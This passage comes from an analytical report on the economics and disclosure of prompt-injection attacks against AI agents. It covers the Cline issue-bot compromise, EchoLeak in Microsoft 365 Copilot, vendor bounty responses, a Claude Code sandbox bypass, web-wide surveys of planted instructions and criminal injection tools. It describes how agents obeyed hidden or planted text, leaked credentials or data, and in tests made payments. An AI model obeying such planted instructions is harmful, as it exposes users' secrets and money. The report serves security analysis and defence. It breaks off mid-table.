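Khan did not test on Cline's own repository, as he stressed in an update reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But he tested in public, which revealed the method more than five weeks before he meant to disclose it. His article of 9 February, however, finally made Cline fix the vulnerability.

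It is less clear who made the release. Bargury attributed both the break-in and the release to the same GitHub account with high confidence, but the working notes of the investigation, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether a third person had obtained the stolen tokens. The notes are more convincing, because the archives record who opened the issue but not what happened to the tokens afterwards.

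Cline left the private report unaddressed for 39 days, which gave the intruder his opportunity. The company later told Khan that the delay was "unacceptable". When it did respond, on 9 February, it acted quickly and replaced its tokens for the two marketplaces, but it deleted the wrong npm token, which left the opportunity open. Cline then checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, saw none active, and concluded that the job was finished, because the exposed token did not appear on that page.

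When Khan passed on the anonymous warning, Cline replied that the old tokens no longer worked and that it had audited every release since 21 December without finding an unauthorised one. The audit was correct, but it could not rule out a stolen token that still worked, because a thief who has not yet used a token leaves nothing in the release history. Testing whether the old tokens still worked would have been a better check.

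Cline could also have made the stolen token useless by restricting token-based publishing, as the npm documentation recommends. It already published through a safer system that gives the release job a short-lived credential each time, but Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the company had apparently left token-based publishing open as well. Two months before the attack, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) that it had cancelled an older class of tokens and turned on two-factor authentication by default for new packages. Existing packages, however, kept their settings. Cline also required a maintainer to approve production releases, but the stolen token let the intruder skip that step.

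### How much skill the copy required

Khan found the flaw within eleven days of the bot's arrival. He could be that quick because he and others had already done most of the work needed to find it. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had described the same general weakness and reported that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Underhill (2025) covered that warning in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* on 4 December, more than two weeks before Cline added its bot. Khan had also already written and freely released a tool that automated the later, conventional steps of the attack. Nobody has published how many hours this took, but it was specialist work and included research that Khan had done for other targets.

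Repeating the first step of the attack cost almost nothing, because the intruder could reuse Khan's research. He needed a free GitHub account, wording he could read in Khan's tests, a downloadable tool, and somewhere to receive the stolen tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model at the time, but it complied on every attempt in Khan's tests. According to Bargury's timeline, the intruder opened his issue 12 minutes after making his own copy of Cline's code.

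The later steps probably took him more effort. He kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January, and the traces Khan found were failed runs of the nightly job, which suggests that the tool did not work smoothly at first. Someone who had only pasted the text would have had to work out why nothing arrived. This intruder was probably not a beginner. A day or two earlier, the same account had tried a different, conventional attack on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which according to Bargury had invited bug hunters to look for flaws there. An amateur with a good AI coding assistant might have managed the same repairs, but the Cline case does not show this.

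Khan and Snyk agree that none of the techniques was new. Khan argues that the agent made it easier to get in. Previously, an outsider generally had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find an ordinary flaw in the automation to reach a company's release system. If a human had been sorting the issues, the intruder's text would have been an odd bug report. The weakness in the shared files would still have existed, but he would have needed another way to reach it.

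Once the bot was gone, the method no longer worked against Cline, and attackers could reuse it only on other projects with the same weakness. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for such projects. They wrote a program that traces whether text from outsiders can reach an agent, or a script that relies on the agent's output, and ran it on 13,392 automated jobs that use AI. It flagged 519, and they confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496, or nearly 4% of the jobs tested. Only 21 of the 1,033 ready-made components they examined for such jobs offered an explicit control over who could start them. Many of the 496 flaws would probably give an intruder much less access than Cline's did, because the count includes agents that can only label issues or post comments.

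Few attackers seem to be exploiting coding agents on GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and proposed code changes, mostly from the year to September 2026. They looked for text that agents can read but people cannot see on the page, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that maintainers ran themselves, as Cline did. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

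The count of 43 attempts is too low because it covers only hidden text. The Cline intruder put the instructions in the issue's title, where anyone could read them, so the method would have missed that attack. Even so, if such attacks were an easy way to make money, there should be far more of them. About one in five of the attacks counted named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read that project's configuration first. Herley thought this kind of effort per victim would keep most targets safe, and the agent has not removed it. An attacker can place the text for free but still has to learn what a particular agent can reach and how to get from there to something valuable.

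### An attack that earned nothing

The altered release, version 2.3.0, differed from the ordinary Cline program only by an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can control much of it. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted about 4,000 downloads. The discussion site LWN repeated a blog's headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), but the number of downloads can exceed the number of machines because automated build systems often download the same program repeatedly.

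Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells tools for detecting such releases, called OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install because it can run commands, read credentials and keep working after a restart. Plate, of the competitor Endor Labs, judged the impact low and the attack closer to a prank. Plate's reading fits the facts better. The release installed OpenClaw but did not start the background service that Likhith described, and it fetched the latest version, which did not have the serious flaw he mentioned in older ones. A reader on LWN added that OpenClaw does nothing until its owner connects it to a model. Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Cline found no evidence of leaked data.

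Nobody knows why the intruder chose OpenClaw. LWN readers suggested that it was a joke, an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation figures, or a scare story by someone selling security products. Bargury thought that a bug hunter wanted to demonstrate the flaw. The email of 10 February fits that explanation, if the same person sent it, because a thief who planned to sell the tokens would have had no reason to announce that they still worked. Cline's assurance the next day that the tokens no longer worked may have provoked the release, but this is a guess.

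The intruder earned nothing, so m, the cash-out share in the earlier formula, was zero. He spent a few days on the attack and took some risk of arrest. The incident is therefore good evidence of how little effort a break-in takes, but not of whether a thief could have made money, because this intruder apparently did not try.

Herley gave a bulk price of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers. At that price, access to the 4,000 machines would have brought in roughly $400 to $720, which is little for several days of skilled work. But the price is old and applies to ordinary home computers. Likhith pointed out that developers' machines and build systems often hold passwords to their employers' cloud accounts and code. A thief who could sort through what he stole might therefore have found a few machines worth more than all the rest together.

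The tokens for the editor extension were potentially worth far more. They were exposed along with the npm token and worked until Cline replaced them on 9 February. At the same bulk price, the extension's five million installations would be worth between $500,000 and $900,000. That is the upper limit at that price, because one person may account for several installations and many would not have updated before Cline withdrew a malicious version. A malicious release that reached 1% of them would have given the thief 50,000 machines, worth $5,000 to $9,000 in bulk and perhaps much more if he picked out the valuable ones.

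He would not have needed to find these victims or persuade them. Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads a month works out at about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the 4,000 downloads were Cline's normal traffic. An attacker who captures a software release has to break in only once, and the publisher then delivers his code to every customer. Speed matters more to him than concealment. The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. California time, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it after 14 minutes, but Cline did not withdraw it until about 11:30.

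Other intruders have used the same kind of access to do harm. In October 2026 someone placed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension contained a backdoor, which gives an intruder a way into the computer later, and stayed in the marketplace for about 11 hours, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Only people who installed or updated it through Cursor's marketplace were at risk, so the marketplace's reach again determined how far the attack could spread. The same month, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described a case even closer to Cline's, in which attackers used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens, then published a package that stole credentials and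 installed a backdoor.

*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in August Amazon had linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on software packages. A group like that presumably has its own ways of using stolen credentials. A low-skill attacker who copied the Cline method would have to sell what he found and accept the buyer's price. Easier entry may therefore earn the most for organised groups, which could have got in anyway and can now also buy from amateurs.

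### What the bot saved, and for whom

Cline has not published how much work the bot saved, but GitHub's numbering gives a rough limit because issues and proposed code changes share a single series. The intruder's issue of 28 January was number 8904, and Cline's fix of 9 February was number 9211, so about 25 items arrived each day. If all of them were issues and the bot saved five minutes on each, it would have saved about 107 hours over the 50 days it ran. That would be useful to a small team, but it is only about three weeks of one employee's work.

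If somebody spent fifteen minutes checking a machine and removing OpenClaw for each of the 4,000 downloads, users spent 1,000 hours in total, more than nine times as much. The fifteen minutes is an invented figure, and many users probably never noticed or never checked. But this release was a harmless prank. After a hostile one, every user would have had to replace the passwords and keys on the affected machine, and some would have had to find out whether an intruder had already used them against their employers or customers.

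Users had almost no way to prevent this. They could not see that Cline had a bot, and installing updates promptly is normally good security practice. They could have waited a couple of days before installing any new version, but that would also have delayed real fixes. Cline could have avoided the loss with little effort by keeping the default limit on who could start the agent, reading its security mail, or deleting the right token. Google, whose own project had the weakness that Daelman described, fixed it within four days of hearing about it.

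Cline had to investigate the attack, rebuild its release process and explain itself in public, and the AI Incident Database lists the company among those harmed. But it kept whatever the bot saved and bore only part of the risk, much like the computer owners in Varian's example. There is also no visible sign that many customers left. In a later post about an upgrade to the editor extension, Cline said it had 11 million users.

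## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and how vendors disclose such flaws

Meta and Cline fixed their flaws only after intruders had used them, but Microsoft fixed one in time in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs. Copilot can read an employee's email and any company files the employee can open. In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security announced a flaw it called EchoLeak, which it said could have let an outsider make Copilot leak this data by sending the employee a single ordinary-looking email. Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft had finished fixing it in May. Microsoft said that no customer had been harmed.

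The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot would find the email later, while gathering material to answer a question from the employee, and would follow the instructions in it. The employee would see a normal answer, perhaps with what looked like a broken image, while the most sensitive material Copilot had gathered went to the attacker. Copilot could not send email or change records by itself, so an attacker could take only what that employee was entitled to read, which may be a great deal in a legal or finance department.

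Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, the attacker needed no account and no help from the victim. The scores measure how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone would profit from it. In the advisory containing its 9.3 rating, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft called exploitation "less likely".

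Outsiders cannot easily check that nobody was harmed. A customer would hardly have noticed the leak, and the data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. Microsoft has the best records, but it also has an interest in finding no victims. Aim had a reason to report victims, since they would have made its discovery bigger news, but it reported none either. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a working product, but the only people known to have done so were the researchers who found the flaw.

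### What it cost to find

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim co-founder Adir Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally. The size of the team is not public. Assuming two to four people worked full time and each cost Aim $200,000 a year, finding the flaw cost between $100,000 and $200,000. This estimate may be too high, because the same work taught Aim how to protect other assistants.

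Aim also built on earlier discoveries. In February 2024 a researcher found a flaw in Copilot that let a phishing email extract data from the victim's inbox, though the victim still had to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed it that July. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted a dozen products with the same general kind of leak. Aim went further by getting past several safeguards in a row and removing the need for a click.

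The bounties that vendors pay outsiders for privately reporting flaws are another indication of cost. It is unclear what Microsoft paid Aim, if anything. In early 2026 Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for a critical Copilot flaw that disclosed information, up to $20,000 for one that allowed command injection, and $30,000 for the worst kinds. EchoLeak could count as either of the first two, since Microsoft's advisory calls it both. At $200,000 a year, $8,000 buys about two weeks of a researcher's time and $20,000 about five. The offer lasted a month and was open only to participants in a hacking event. It also excluded types of flaw that Microsoft was already seeking to fix broadly, which might rule out many prompt injections.

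A bounty on that scale would not have covered Aim's costs. But Aim sells protection for AI agents, and finding a famous flaw in a Microsoft product is good advertising.

Finding flaws has probably become cheaper since then. Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products and could also reflect more people reporting smaller flaws.

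### If the method had leaked early

More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. If a copy of Aim's email had reached a criminal forum in February 2025, before Microsoft had a fix, an attacker might have sent it to ten employees at each business for perhaps $500 in total, or half a cent per email. If Copilot had picked up one email in a hundred, the attacker would have received data from 1,000 employees at 50 cents each. The cost and success rate are invented, but even if the 50-cent estimate is ten times too low, each leak would cost $5.

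The attacker would then have had to make money from fragments of other people's work. Searching them would have cost little, since Carlini and colleagues paid no more than $100 to have a model search half a million emails for passwords. Selling the results or blackmailing the companies takes more effort, but a single buyer paying $500 would have covered his costs, and he could have earned far more from one working password to a payment system. The bracketed term in the earlier formula would probably have been positive, which is why the time before the repair matters so much.

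Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss considered very slow. It tried a repair in April and found further problems in May. Finding the right teams and explaining an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them also added to the delay. Microsoft would presumably have moved faster if criminals had already been using the method. Meta switched off its faulty tool the day it discovered the thefts, and Microsoft could similarly have disabled parts of Copilot while it worked on a proper repair. It could also have blocked the leaked wording within hours, which would have stopped a low-skill attacker, though an expert might have reworded the email.

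Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so the final repair protected every customer at once. Customers who run a vendor's software themselves install repairs at different times. With the steady repair rate λ in Allodi and colleagues' model, the share of customers still vulnerable each day, added up over all the days after a repair is released, equals 1/λ. If half the customers install the repair within 30 days, λ is about 0.023 a day and 1/λ is about 43 days, so attackers gain as much opportunity as they would from 43 more days with every customer vulnerable. The figure is about 260 days if it takes 180 days for half the customers to install the repair, and zero if the vendor repairs the software centrally.

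Publishing a patch can start attacks on software that customers must update themselves, because it shows attackers where to look. AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), so customers have less time to update than they used to. Low-skill attackers benefit most, since they could not have found the flaw on their own.

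A single product can have both kinds of flaw. Microsoft told customers they had nothing to do about *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, but said they had to act on *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*. Customers who buy Copilot may not realise that its security depends partly on employees updating their phones.

A central fix also removes only the flaw it targets. In June 2026 researchers disclosed another way to make Copilot leak email, files and one-time login codes, this time after the victim clicked a link, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Gruss expected such flaws to recur until someone redesigns agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Until then, experts will probably keep finding new leaks, but a low-skill attacker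 has to wait for each one to become public, and by then it may no longer work on a hosted service.

### What buyers can find out about security

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. Programs that check a company's computers for known flaws use these numbers to identify outdated software. Many vendors, including Microsoft, assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

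The catalogue suits software that customers install, because customers who see a new number know to update. Cloud providers traditionally did not disclose flaws on their own servers unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explained that a rule added in 2019 allowed a number for a cloud flaw only if customers had to act. The practice drew complaints. Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" repairing a flaw in its Azure cloud service and playing down the risk, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers*.

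Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. It cited a new rule that recommends a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. EchoLeak received one of these numbers, and Microsoft's advisory gives "further transparency" as the number's only purpose. But vendors don't have to follow the rule, and they judge which of their own flaws are serious enough.

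Transparency has an economic purpose, which the economist George Akerlof explained in a 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Anderson's paper on security incentives illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers do not, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thought the same pressure keeps price and quality low in security products.

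A company choosing between two AI assistants can test how well each summarises a document, but it can't easily test how well each resists a hostile email. That kind of testing took Aim's experts three months. If one vendor charges an extra $5 a month per user because it has spent more on security, the buyer has little reason to believe the product is safer. The vendor then has to absorb the cost or spend less on security.

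Published flaws are among the few things a buyer can count, but the count is misleading. Microsoft has listed several for Copilot. A competitor that lists none may have had none or may not have disclosed them, and the buyer cannot tell which. A vendor that publishes its flaws when others don't therefore makes its own product look worse. The lists are comparable only if every vendor publishes.

Akerlof's used-car model fits agents imperfectly because its sellers know the quality of their cars. Microsoft had protected Copilot with several safeguards and apparently did not know that an email could get past them all. Buyers can therefore learn more from advisories about how quickly a vendor deals with flaws than about how many remain. Researchers reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, in less than half the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak.

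### Bounties without advisories

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that a stranger's text on GitHub could make one of the company's agents reveal a project's credentials. He and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, then found the same weakness in agents from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Like Cline's bot, all three agents read text from outsiders while having access to secret credentials. Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026) describes the attacks and the vendors' responses.

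| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one tool and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Gave the model further protective instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its agent at 9.4, slightly higher than EchoLeak's rating. At the salary assumed earlier, the company's $100 bounty pays for about one hour of work.

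Anthropic told Guan that its product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, Anthropic now advises customers to use the agent only on code from people they trust, and to have a maintainer approve anything from outside first. GitHub initially closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after he supplied more evidence, and called the problem an "architectural limitation". None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions for *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026).

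The vendors have a point, because an advisory normally tells customers to install a repaired version, and a design weakness may not have one. Many projects were also safe, since GitHub by default withholds credentials from automated jobs that run on an outsider's proposed code. But a security reviewer is most useful on code from strangers, and customers who installed Anthropic's agent before the warning had no reason to reread the documentation. If they had known about the weakness, they could have prevented the loss by spending a few minutes restricting the agent.

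Guan told Lyons that some customers were certainly still using a vulnerable version. Companies often pin a tool to one version so that an update can't break their system, and a vendor can't repair those copies from its own servers. A CVE number would have been useful here because customers had to act, which was the one condition of the stricter 2019 rule. Customers of the coding agents received no CVE number, although Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak, which required no action from its customers.

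An advisory would have reached customers who maintain their software but do not follow security researchers' blogs, though it might not have reached everyone. Cline added its bot despite Daelman's public warning and left a private report unanswered. Scanning programs usually look for outdated versions, so they would also miss an up-to-date agent with careless settings.

Guan and Anthropic later disagreed over a fix rather than a design weakness. Guan found that an attacker could get around the barrier that limits which internet addresses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may contact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reported his complaint that the company had fixed this without a CVE number or a mention in its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw. It had put the fix in its public code on 27 March 2026 and released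 it on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. In its reply, Anthropic did not explain why customers should not be told that the barrier had been faulty since October.

### Quiet repair or publication

Vendors have good reasons to keep some flaws quiet, at least for a while. Low-skill attackers depend on published methods, and even the more capable intruder at Cline copied one. If a vendor can't fully repair a flaw, a detailed description may help attackers for as long as the flaw lasts. Guan told SecurityWeek that his method, with different wording, would still work in principle against Anthropic's agent. Customers of a hosted service also usually have nothing to install when a flaw is fixed. Microsoft accepted that some customers would not want to read about such flaws and gave them a way to filter out the notices.

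Security teams are also short of time. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes vendors struggling to find the real flaws among large numbers of AI-written reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub split its program into a public and a private one for the same reason. If vendors had to publish something about every plausible report, they would have even less time to fix flaws.

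However, a password that an agent has leaked still works after the vendor fixes the flaw, and the customer will replace it only if someone tells them about the leak. Cline's stolen token remained usable for eight days after the company removed its bot. Publication also helps other vendors. Aim waited until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, then published its research in the hope that companies with similar products would "wake up".

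Repairing a flaw without announcing it often hides the flaw better from customers than from skilled attackers. Anthropic's repair was in its public code, where anyone could read it, including an attacker with an AI agent that looks for such changes. Customers who read only the release notes learned nothing about it.

Bounties as low as $100 strengthen the case for publication. When a vendor pays so little, researchers work largely for reputation, which they get by publishing. If vendors also asked them never to publish, researchers would have less reason to study agents, and some might sell their findings to criminals instead.

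Vendors can resolve much of the disagreement by disclosing which versions have a flaw, how long it existed and what customers should check, without explaining how to exploit it. Microsoft described EchoLeak in a single sentence. Critics quoted by Data Center Knowledge found such notices from Microsoft too cryptic to help them decide what to repair first, but customers can learn even from a cryptic notice that they need to investigate. Researchers can safely publish the method for exploiting a hosted service once the flaw is repaired, unless other products share it. For software that customers install, researchers could delay publication. If half of the remaining customers update every 30 days, one in eight would still be exposed after 90 days.

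By August 2026 the practice had begun to change. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference described new flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic assigned a CVE number to the flaw in its agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Competitors have also begun to publish flaws in each other's products. Microsoft researchers announced that Anthropic's agent for GitHub could expose a project's credentials. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had paid Guan $500 for the same kind of flaw but published no advisory.

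## Hidden instructions on web pages and the criminal tools for planting them

By early 2026, anyone could read how researchers had hijacked AI agents and try the same thing on their own web page for almost nothing. Agents constantly visit web pages to look up documentation, compare prices or summarise articles, so a page is an easy place to leave an indirect prompt injection. Several groups have searched the web for these injections and found thousands, but no confirmed victims. Most were jokes, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI companies' software away.

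### What the searches found

Google's threat researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. The remaining instructions were mainly pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, self-promotion, and attempts to drive agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. A few site owners had tried to make agents hand over data or delete files, but these attempts looked like experiments. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, though copying them would have taken little effort.

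The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Giancarlo Pellegrino searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Adding examples from two services that scan the internet for connected machines gave them 15,387 injections to sort by aim.

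| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Make an agent run a harmful command | 157 |
| Extract an agent's instructions or secrets | 13 |

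Some injections are counted under more than one aim. Of the 13 extraction attempts, nine were aimed at the agent's own instructions and only four at other secrets.

Most of the people who planted these injections were probably not thieves. Site operators had written four in five of the injections in the archive themselves, and the usual targets were programs that collect text for AI companies. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of some of the pages, and two thirds of those copies already contained an injection. The copies dated from October 2024, when far fewer agents could spend money or open a company's files.

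The newest study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), examined only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 snapshot. Headers are technical lines that a web server sends with each page and a browser does not display. Nearly 8,000 sites had put content for AI systems in their headers, usually a pointer to a file or service meant for agents. Thirty sites had attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A week later, Signals Corps, the company behind the study, reported two attempts among 113,457 sites that publish a special file for AI agents. These figures cannot confirm or refute the 32% rise that Google reported, because they cover different text, but they show no sign of a rush by criminals.

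### The most alarming examples

Security companies have concentrated on the worst cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reports what the company's own monitoring detected. Attempts to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of detections, attempts to destroy data 14.2%, attempts to get past AI moderation 9.5%, and attempts to make an agent spend money 6.2%. By contrast, harmful commands were only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues sorted. Much of the difference probably comes from where each group looked and how it defined its categories. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how common injections are on the web as a whole.

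Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wants, because defenders can rarely see which attacks work. It therefore gave a critical rating to a hidden comment containing an instruction for agents to delete their database, although most agents that read the page may not have a database.

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples in April, which its researchers found by searching live sites for a few common phrases. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani treats all ten as evidence that attackers are using the technique as a weapon. Only two were attempts to get money. One site owner wanted agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another wanted a donation through the payment company Stripe. A third wanted a secret key, but the hidden text also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking puzzle, so the page may have been part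 of a game. Two more tried to make an agent delete files or open a site's administration page.

The other five would have earned little or nothing. One site owner asked for a poem about corn. Another, a consultant, asked for credit for his work and for repeated mentions of cows. A third labelled the hidden text "AI funnies".

Sewani thought that similar wording on different sites pointed to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they identified, but no evidence of coordination. Site owners copying a joke from one another would produce the same repetition as a criminal toolkit. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

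These reports overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the problem. The page seeking $5,000 appears in both the Forcepoint and Unit 42 collections. Unit 42 also described a page meant to make agents buy $45 running shoes, and the security company Zscaler later linked the same site to a campaign it was investigating.

### Has anyone been robbed?

That campaign is the most likely to have been a real theft. According to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, a fraudster created fake documentation for a piece of programming software and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told AI coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. Ten linked code repositories led to similar pages, so the fraudster had put some effort into the campaign.

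The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than $3, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier frauds. Even a payment of exactly $3 would not have shown that an agent had paid, because the page also offered the worthless key to human programmers.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the page, and 4 of the 26 models it tried made the payment. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Zscaler called its test results "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses, which Zscaler had not reported. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) more carefully attributed the results to the company's own sandboxed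 tests.

Unit 42 was similarly inconsistent about a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The seller made 24 separate attempts to get an AI system to approve the advertisement, using instructions hidden in the page. Unit 42 called this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertising check, but then wrote that it knew of no confirmed success against a checker in use.

None of these sources confirms that an agent outside a test paid an attacker or gave him anything valuable. A planted instruction benefits the attacker only if an agent visits the page, its software passes the hidden text to the model, and the model obeys. The agent also needs a suitable tool, and no spending limit or human approval requirement can block the action. An attacker who wants money must then manage to keep it. A count of planted texts measures how many people have attempted the first step, planting an instruction.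 When Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 real injections to 13 models and asked for a summary of each page, the models rarely complied, but this tested only one later step, whether the model obeys.

A count of planted texts can also miss successful attacks. One page may fool many agents, and an attacker can show the hidden text only to AI agents, so an archive never records it. The searches don't cover emails, internal documents or support requests, which are a large part of what a company's agent reads, so they would have missed an attack like EchoLeak. A company might not notice a $3 purchase either. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that no thefts have happened, but stronger evidence against large losses, which somebody would probably have noticed.

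Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Signals Corps also had a reason to publicise any victim they found, because a confirmed theft would have helped them sell protection against such attacks. Google sells AI agents, so it has an interest in reassuring customers as well as warning them.

### Attack tools for $150 a month

The tools on sale to criminals cover some of the channels that web searches miss. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising separate injection generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. Invitations may be the most convenient for attackers because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one before the employee does anything.

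Proofpoint had seen files produced by some of these tools, so at least those tools existed. One PDF contained no malicious code, and virus scanners did not flag it, but the tool had put the instructions in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint called the methods experimental. It had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale, even though its business is filtering email.

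Proofpoint suspected that criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked so well. This fits Allodi and colleagues' model of the work-averse attacker. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Proofpoint had still not established wide exploitation of the technique.

For a subscriber, the $150 is part of the fixed cost, F, in the earlier formula. Suppose he sends injections by email at half a cent each, and one email in a thousand gets an agent to do what he wants (both figures are invented). The table shows how much he would have to do each month to break even on average. The $3, $45 and $5,000 are sums that attackers sought through real pages, and the $200 is the price of a stolen account in the earlier helpdesk example.

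| Income per paid success | Paid successes to cover the $150 | Emails to break even if every success pays | Emails to break even if one in twenty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 50 | Never | Never |
| $45 | 4 | 3,750 | Never |
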